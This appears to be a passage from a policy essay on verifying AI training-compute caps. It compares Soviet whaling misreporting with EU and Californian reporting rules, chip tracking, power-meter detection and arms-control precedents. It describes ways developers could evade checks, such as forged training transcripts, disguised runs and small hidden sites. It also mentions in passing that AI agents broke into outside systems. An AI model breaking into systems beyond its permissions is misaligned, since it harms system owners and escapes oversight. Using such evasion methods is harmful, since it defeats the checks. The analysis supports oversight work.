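A model can also go unreported when two companies train it in turn. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The finished model has used 1.05 × 10²⁵, but apparently neither company has to notify anyone, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third. However, the one-third test is only a guide, and the European Commission could still decide to classify the model if it learned about it.

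None of these choices involves a false statement. The Soviet fleets had to report fictitious fin whales to hide the blue whales they caught, whereas an AI developer near a threshold can often get the figure it wants by choosing among defensible methods. This matters little for companies far above 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would matter a great deal under a cap, because developers would design their training runs to end just below it.

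### What officials can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to request documents and information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. None of these powers lets officials enter a data centre, and most of the relevant data centres are outside the EU. Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but not how much compute was used to train it. To check a compute figure, officials would have to rely mainly on the developer's own documents.

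They would also need time and staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit using the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect. For developers who have signed an approved code of practice, the European Commission mainly monitors whether they follow the code, according to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*.

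On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that officials asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. They also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention compute. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can then be fined if it still doesn't answer.

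The choice of subjects is understandable, because several companies' AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer and security was more urgent than the accuracy of a FLOP count. In September a European Commission spokesman warned developers that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

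The EU's fines are large enough to matter, since a company with a turnover of €20 billion could lose €600 million. California's are small compared with the cost of training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilisation takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A single maximum fine under SB 53 is less than 1 percent of that. Soviet whalers' fines were also small compared with their bonuses.

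### Estimates from outside

Researchers without official powers also estimate training compute. Epoch AI keeps a public database of models. If a developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, Epoch multiplies them as above. Otherwise it works from reports about the chips and the length of the run, or infers the compute from how well the model performs relative to others. It labels an estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative" if it is 90 percent sure that the true figure lies within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, respectively.

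Even with the best of these labels, "confident", an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP means somewhere between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵, so it could not establish that a model had crossed the EU threshold. The estimates are most accurate for developers who publish the details of their training, who probably have the least to hide.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. This fits with Nesov cutting his guess for the Claude Opus 4 models by a factor of four. Outsiders had apparently assumed that better models needed more compute, and had underrated Anthropic's algorithms.

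If honest developers routinely use less compute than outsiders estimate, a declaration below their estimate is weak evidence of cheating. A developer that had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and declared 5 × 10²⁵ could give the same explanation as Anthropic, and outsiders could not tell the two cases apart. Kaplan's statement is probably true, but it is a company's account of its own compute. Regulators can still use outside estimates to decide where to look first.

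### From the factory ship to the regulator

The EU's chain of reporting resembles the one that ended at the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics (BIWS), but the authority at the end of it has more power:

| Step | Soviet whaling | EU compute rules |
|---|---|---|
| First count | Crews and scientists fill in a form for each whale | Engineers log chips and hours, or parameters and tokens |
| Original records | Secret, in state institutes | Confidential, with the developer |
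| Chance to alter the figure | Inspectors, fleet officers and the ministry | The developer |
| Report | Weekly, from the government to the BIWS | One notice, from the developer to the European Commission |
| Power to demand the records | None | European Commission |
| Power to punish | The Soviet government | European Commission |
| What the public sees | Catches by species and season | A list of models |

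The most important difference is who receives the report. The Soviet ministry that compiled the catch figures also ran the fleets and set their targets, while the European Commission does not own an AI developer and gains nothing from a low figure. An international cap could lose this advantage if each government collected declarations from its own companies and passed on a total. The international body would then be in much the same position as the BIWS, and governments would have a motive to protect their strongest developers.

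The whaling system was better in one respect because it published its figures, which allowed Clapham and Ivashchenko to expose Japan's false whale lengths decades later. The current text of *Article 52* of the Act, on the European Commission's page, requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but it protects trade secrets and does not require the list to include compute. Without published figures, independent researchers cannot look for odd patterns like those that revealed the false whaling data.

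### Protection for insiders

Many people knew the true Soviet catches, and several biologists kept the evidence, but they had nobody safe to give it to. An engineer who knows that an AI developer has understated its compute can now report it to the AI Office. The Office runs a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Office has separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build products on the models. The Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower law, which forbids retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act.

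SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the law or serious dangers to the public, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. The employees who know how many chips ran, and for how long, may work in a different department. California's general whistleblower law also covers them, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and an engineer may not be sure that leaving synthetic data out of a compute total breaks any law.

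An engineer in San Francisco could send evidence to the AI Office, but would have trouble enforcing European protections against an American employer. Even so, such a report is probably the most likely way for officials to discover a false figure today, since 36 people could learn from it which documents to ask for.

Whistleblower laws help least when the government wants the figure hidden. The Soviet biologists feared the state more than any employer, and an engineer on a secret government training run would be in a similar position. An international agreement would therefore need to let insiders report directly to a body outside their country and give them somewhere safe to live afterwards.

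## Can compute be verified without the developer's word?

Inspectors could in principle check a developer's compute without trusting its figures, but no complete system exists yet. They could repeat parts of a declared training run, and the few companies that make AI chips could record where each chip goes. However, most of the technical methods are still designs or laboratory tests, and smugglers already get chips past American export controls. Satellites reliably find only large data centres. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would probably go undetected and could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

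Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. All three tasks have to succeed, because a gap in any one is enough for someone to cheat.

### Checking a declared training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could check a training run without seeing the developer's secrets. The method relies on training being nearly repeatable. Two runs that start with the same parameters (also called weights) and use the same data and settings end with almost the same weights. Hardly any other run would produce those weights, so inspectors can use them to identify the run.

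1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from the data. Different data gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the code.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model saved at intervals. It gives the inspectors only a hash of the transcript, so it cannot change the transcript later.
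3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of a run that explains it.
5. On a computer that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training, each from one saved copy of the model to the next. They check that the resulting weights nearly match.

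Inspectors can check the transcript of a training run by repeating parts of the run, but the results can't match exactly because tiny differences in the hardware make two runs drift apart. Repeating only short stretches limits the drift and takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. Once the inspectors accept the transcript, they can calculate the run's FLOP from it.

The main weakness is that a developer might forge a transcript. Researchers have already fooled published tests of this kind, and a government might be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. Shavit left the design of a secure test as an open problem in 2023, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed it as one.

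A simpler trick is to declare one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that the developer can regenerate from a short declared number. But this would also stop developers from training an old model further, which they often have good reasons to do.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If one chip in 1,000 holds evidence of a forbidden run, 2,300 random inspections have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one:

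1 − 0.999²³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide if there were 10 million chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. More chips or a lower cap would require more inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million advanced AI chips. If each were as fast as an H100, Shavit's formula would require about 1.5 million inspections a year for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, that would take about 1,500 inspectors, which an industry whose chips cost around $30,000 each could afford. Even then, the 90 percent figure applies only to runs that reach twice the cap, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the cap does not show a violation.

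### Six layers of evidence

Shavit's method takes its evidence from the developer's own chips. Baker and colleagues add other sources of evidence, arranged in six layers. They intend each layer to be capable of revealing a violation alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Limited versions exist, but are probably not secure enough |
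| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | Needs development; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare readings with the declared work and repeat parts of it | Can be added to existing sites, but the analysis needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready |
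| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Already available to major powers |

Security features in the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips did, but the owner could spend months trying to defeat them in private. Such features have a poor record so far. Intel reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Manufacturers can fix some of these with new software, but others are permanent and can only be removed by replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

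Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both sides can examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would hash and time-stamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to make room for them.

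The layers that depend on people need no new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Soviet catch figures are a reason for caution because they stayed secret for decades even though many people knew them. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a hidden project.

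Until the technical layers work, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten would let the authorities cut a site's power if inspectors cannot tell what it is being used for. That would prevent a violation, but a government would probably not agree to it unless shutdowns were rare. Better technical methods would make them rarer, so they matter even to an agreement that could in theory do without them.

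### What a power meter can show

Training a large model makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second, because the chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging their results, which takes less power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on the building's supply could detect this rhythm at a site whose operator claimed to be using its main system only to answer users' requests.

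In simulations, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They also tried eight ways of disguising a run. The best of these escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but with a full day of readings the method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model while using the disguise.

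These results are encouraging, but no one has yet repeated them at a real data centre, and other machinery with a regular cycle can cause false alarms. The method might also miss much of reinforcement learning. A model generating attempts at a task does nearly the same work as one answering users, so it probably wouldn't produce the rhythm.

Measuring how much computation took place is harder. Every operation uses energy, so the electricity a site consumes should limit the work it can hide. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the effect on Nvidia's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, inspectors with only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure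 can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It fell to 5.9 percent if inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose several other restrictions.

A margin of 5.9 percent would be good enough for many purposes, but at a site with 10,000 H100s it amounts to

0.059 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,

which is enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take 54 years. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower cap does not in itself make known sites harder to control, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. That is true only if the monitoring is almost exact, and power readings are not.

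Researchers have begun to test such methods on newer hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a real H200, a successor to the H100, including some taken while training was hidden among declared work for users. Testing one chip on a bench is still very different from checking a working data centre whose owner wants the check to fail.

### Objections about secrecy

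A developer might accept a cap but refuse the checks, because inspectors from a rival country would be well placed to steal its models, data and training methods. The devices they installed could also be used to spy on the data centre or sabotage it.

Shavit's trusted computer is meant to address the first worry, and Baker and colleagues explain how it could work. The inspectors supply and guard the machines, so they know the test runs properly. The developer controls what leaves the building and can make sure the inspectors learn little more than whether it passed. For taps and sensors, both sides could agree on one simple design, take random samples apart and keep the devices off the internet.

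A chip feature called Confidential Computing could do a similar job without a special building. It lets people run an agreed program on data from several parties without showing any party's data to the others. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But the feature depends on the same chip security that Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to break.

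These solutions suit tests that both sides agree on in advance, but a human inspector who finds something odd will want to ask more questions, and each answer reveals a little more about the model. Publishing the tests lets everyone look for flaws in them but also helps cheaters prepare, so Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some and keeping others secret.

Governments may also object to disclosing where their chips are, because large data centres could become military targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons, and a list of chips is much less useful to a competitor than a copy of a model.

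Chips that do other work are harder to verify. AI chips can also run climate models, for example, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such work from training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, at least at first, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that the owner let them monitor. A government could train a forbidden model on the exempt chips.

### From the factory to the data centre

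AI chips are easier to count than whales because counting can start before the owner receives them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record every new chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough for now, since governments could halt production if tracking failed.

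Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass from the factory through server makers, distributors and many small resellers. Chips can be smuggled along the way, despite American export controls that restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

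According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia was investigating whether the Singapore-based company Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips, after some attempts to inspect shipments failed. Nvidia said it had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any. The US Justice Department was also investigating.

Inspections that do take place can also fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that non-working replicas, complete with serial-number stickers, stood in for servers that had already gone to China, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar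 and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify everyone's identity and test whether the equipment works.

Another proposal is a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, which the US government could use for random checks. An official would pick a chip from the registry and give its owner a day or two to send it to an American embassy or similar office. An owner who had moved the chip to a forbidden country would struggle to get it back in time. The checks would be little trouble for honest owners, since data centres already replace faulty chips routinely.

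A trusted server could also check a chip's location remotely. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds can be no more than 400 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version. In March 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips.

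This check works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so a theft during shipping goes undetected until the chip fails to appear. It also depends on the secret key staying secure inside the chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say current chips are probably too insecure for that.

Even a perfect registry would show only where a chip is and who owns it. American lawmakers worry that Chinese companies are using the internet to rent restricted chips located in other countries. Developers could evade a compute cap the same way, so auditors would need cloud companies' records of how much computing power each customer received.

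The American agency that enforces the export controls has a small budget and outdated technology, and it must police buyers in countries that may not want to help. Under an international agreement, those countries' governments would have promised to cooperate. But if one of them were secretly buying from the smugglers, the other parties couldn't trust its promise and would have to rely on checks like random returns.

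### Comparing chips with declarations

Once inspectors know how many chips a developer has, they can compare what the chips could have done with what the developer declares. Suppose that a company has 50,000 H100s and usually gets 40 percent of their rated speed. In a year, they can perform about

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.40 = 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the company declares 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 3 × 10²⁶ for serving customers, 1.3 × 10²⁶ is unaccounted for. That would be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or to do 130 separate training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

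The company may have an innocent explanation. If its chips averaged 32 percent of their rated speed, the declared work would account for all their use. The Soviet Union's surplus whaling fleets were similarly ambiguous.

Inspectors of data centres could investigate further, because idle chips use much less power than busy ones. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared work that took longer than it should have, chips that used more power than the work required, and physical readings that do not match the declared work. Inspectors could also ask a company that blamed low speeds to repeat some of the work in front of them. The whaling countries had no comparable right to find out what the extra Soviet ships were doing.

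The comparison works well for finding large discrepancies. But a 5 percent error in this company's total is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could hide 30 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. The comparison also cannot detect chips that the company left off its list.

### Sites too small to find

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

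Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites. To find others, governments could search satellite images for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Its cooling plant would normally belong to a much larger building, but smaller sites look more ordinary.

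The next table sets these differences beside the time a site would need to reach three possible caps. It assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilisation. For 10,000 chips and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the calculation is

10²⁴ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
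|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large and hard to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days | 8 years | 792 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten place the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on one study by Joshua Clymer. Clymer's software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is too few to establish the true limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre contains AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors would have to visit the sites or find other evidence.

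Inspectors could realistically visit every large data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a 0.1 MW site.

These figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

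A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore fairly safe from small hidden sites, because 1,000 chips would need 79 years to exceed it. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is not, so inspectors would have to find sites far too small for satellites to detect reliably, or prevent anyone from assembling one. The plan by Scher and colleagues tries to do this by banning more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, but that is about 600 times fewer chips than satellites can reliably detect.

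Enforcing that ban would depend mostly on chip tracking, which would have to be extremely accurate. The world's stock is about 20 million chips, so a registry that correctly located 99.9 percent of them would still miss about 20,000. That is enough for 20 sites of 1,000 chips, each of which could break the cap within a month.

The people involved might reveal such a site even if the building did not. Scher estimates that the researchers whose work matters to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so intelligence agencies could notice if a group of them disappeared into a secret project. The people who buy the chips and run the site could also reveal it. Tracking these people is probably the best hope of finding a small site, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

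Better algorithms will make small sites more dangerous. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1,000 hidden chips about eight years. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the same chips would need about 80 days after two years. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to keep watch on the most advanced models long enough to prepare defences before others can match them.

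## Have limits with independent checks worked better, and is whaling a fair comparison?

Scientists exposed forbidden production of an ozone-destroying gas within about five years, because they could measure the gas in the air. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq checked only what the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for about two decades. These cases support the claim that whaling lacked independent verification. They also suggest that verification does little good unless inspectors can look for undeclared activity and governments act on the findings. Whaling is a good comparison for self-reported figures, but a weaker one for the supply of chips and how quickly harm could follow.

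### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every year each government reports its country's production and trade to a UN office, the Ozone Secretariat. The protocol has no inspectors of its own, so on paper it resembles the whaling convention.

From 2010 the protocol banned production of CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam, for any use that releases it into the air. Governments reported that this production had stopped. But two scientific networks also measure CFC-11 at 13 sites around the world, most of them far from any factory. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about one part in 52 of the gas each year. If its concentration falls more slowly than that, someone or something must be releasing more. In round numbers, the air held 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and the amount was falling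 by 0.5 percent a year, so yearly emissions were

5,000,000 / 52 − 0.005 × 5,000,000 ≈ 71,000 tonnes.

Scientists estimated that CFC-11 emissions were 69,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2018, up from 56,000 from 2008 to 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking. In 2018 the scientists reported that somebody was probably making the gas again.

Two stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, were close enough to help locate the source. Researchers used weather data to simulate how pollution travels and traced the CFC-11 mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* mentions that the same region also emitted more of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11, which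 was a further clue. The EIA, which also campaigns against whaling, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11.

China inspected factories and tightened enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. According to NOAA (2021), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, this avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021).

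The case is still not fully explained. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, and eastern China accounts for perhaps 60 percent of the global fall in emissions, give or take 30 points. A statement from the University of Bristol, whose researchers took part in the work, warns that much of the gas is still inside new foam and will leak for decades.

Still, the check worked because the wind carried the evidence out of China and officials could not alter it. It also helped that the violators were apparently private companies breaking Chinese law, so the government could stop them without implicating itself. The Soviet whaling ministry would have had to end its own violations.

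The ozone agreement has weaknesses too. It still allows companies to make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* indicates that some of this production goes unreported. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) warns that emissions from such ingredients, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, still exceed reported ones. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the existing network is shrinking.

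AI training leaves nothing comparable in the air. The closest equivalent is a released model that seems too capable for the compute its developer declared. That clue is weak because a model can be unexpectedly efficient, as Anthropic's have been. If a developer keeps its model secret, outsiders don't have even that clue.

### Nuclear inspectors before and after Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Each government declares its material, and inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

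Iraq declared the uranium fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year and found all of it there, including in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. But Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After the invasion, it also began preparing to turn the inspected fuel into a bomb quickly enough that no one could stop it.

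The programme was discovered only because Iraq lost the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered the country to give up its weapons programmes and open any site to inspection. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July, and the inspectors oversaw the programme's destruction.

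The IAEA then began to look for what governments had left out of their declarations. It made more use of intelligence from member states and tested dust from inside nuclear sites, since a few particles can reveal past nuclear work. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose whether to accept. The protocol requires broader declarations and gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

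North Korea was the first test of the new approach. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two places where it might have hidden the waste. The IAEA demanded to see them. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught a false declaration within a year but could not make the government correct it.

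Governments can also ignore inspectors who find nothing. In March 2003 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded later that month, partly over nuclear weapons, and found no revived programme either.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) calls the record of efforts to limit nuclear weapons mixed. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten countries have ever had them, though dozens could build them. Inspections deserve some of the credit, but so do alliances, the cost of a bomb and the fear of nuclear war, and their effects are hard to separate.

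Iraq is the most useful warning for a compute cap. Inspectors could correctly count every chip in every declared data centre and still miss a forbidden training run in an undeclared building next door.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 parties and no body to verify that they comply. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

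The Soviet Union helped launch the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of the work in a nominally civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year but had no right to inspect the plant.

A Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme from inside, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, a year before his adviser revealed the whaling figures. American and British experts then visited some Russian sites, but the visits ended within a few years in a dispute about access. An independent team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. As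 with CFC-11, evidence downwind of the source contradicted the government's denial, but here nobody could collect it for 13 years.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The concern about cheats had some merit, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. AI developers could also object that inspections of their data centres would expose their secrets.

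Finke notes that the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and that Russia accuses the United States. The convention has no inspectorate to settle these accusations. No country has ever left it, but a government that wants to cheat has little reason to leave if nobody checks compliance.

### How much did independent checks matter?

| Case | Declared | Checked | Found | What followed |
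|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | Catches by species | Almost nothing until 1972 | About 180,000 missing whales, made public from 1993 | Corrected statistics, after the hunt had ended |
| CFC-11 | No banned production after 2010 | Air | Rising emissions, reported in 2018 | China tightened enforcement and emissions fell |
| Iraq | Reactor fuel | The declared fuel | Secret enrichment, after a war in 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
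| North Korea | One batch of plutonium | Dust samples, satellite images | Several batches, within a year | It refused inspection and later left |
| Soviet biological weapons | Compliance | Nothing | A large programme, admitted in 1992 | Visits that soon broke down |

In the two cases without real checks, a government lied for about two decades or more. Where the check covered what someone was hiding, the truth came out within about five years. Iraq had inspectors, but until 1991 they weren't checking what it was hiding.

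Five cases can't prove much, especially since the table can't include undiscovered cheating. Even so, the pattern fits whaling well. Whaling lacked both verification and the will to act on the evidence. Posting observers earlier would probably have saved many humpbacks, but it would not have made the IWC follow its own scientists' advice.

### Can a forbidden training run be undone?

Whale stocks can recover if hunting stops, as the humpbacks off eastern Australia did. But an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so once a thief has taken a dangerous model or its developer has published it, no government can be sure of destroying every copy.

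A slow check is therefore much less useful for compute. Exposing the new CFC-11 took five years, and that delay set back the ozone layer's recovery a little. In five years, a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 60 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, at 29 days each. A site with 100,000 could complete six runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

But a model trained above a cap is not necessarily dangerous. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose starts below the compute used for some existing models. The first violation of a cap that low would probably produce a model no more dangerous than existing ones. Inspectors would then have some time to find the site before it produced a more dangerous model, much as a whale stock could survive one season of overhunting. A cap set just below the level at which models become dangerous would not give inspectors that time. The whaling comparison is therefore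 fairer for a low cap than for a high one, although a low cap is harder to verify.

Some whaling losses were also close to permanent. Right whales in the eastern North Pacific have still not recovered from a few years of illegal hunting in the 1960s.

### A growing industry

By the 1960s many whaling companies wanted to leave the industry, and the last big cuts in the catch limit ruled out catches that the fleets could hardly have made anyway. AI companies are in the opposite position. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost triple that of a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

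This makes whaling too hopeful a precedent. The IWC had the most trouble in the 1950s, when whaling was still profitable. A compute cap would have to work under such conditions from the start, and it could not count on falling profits to help later.

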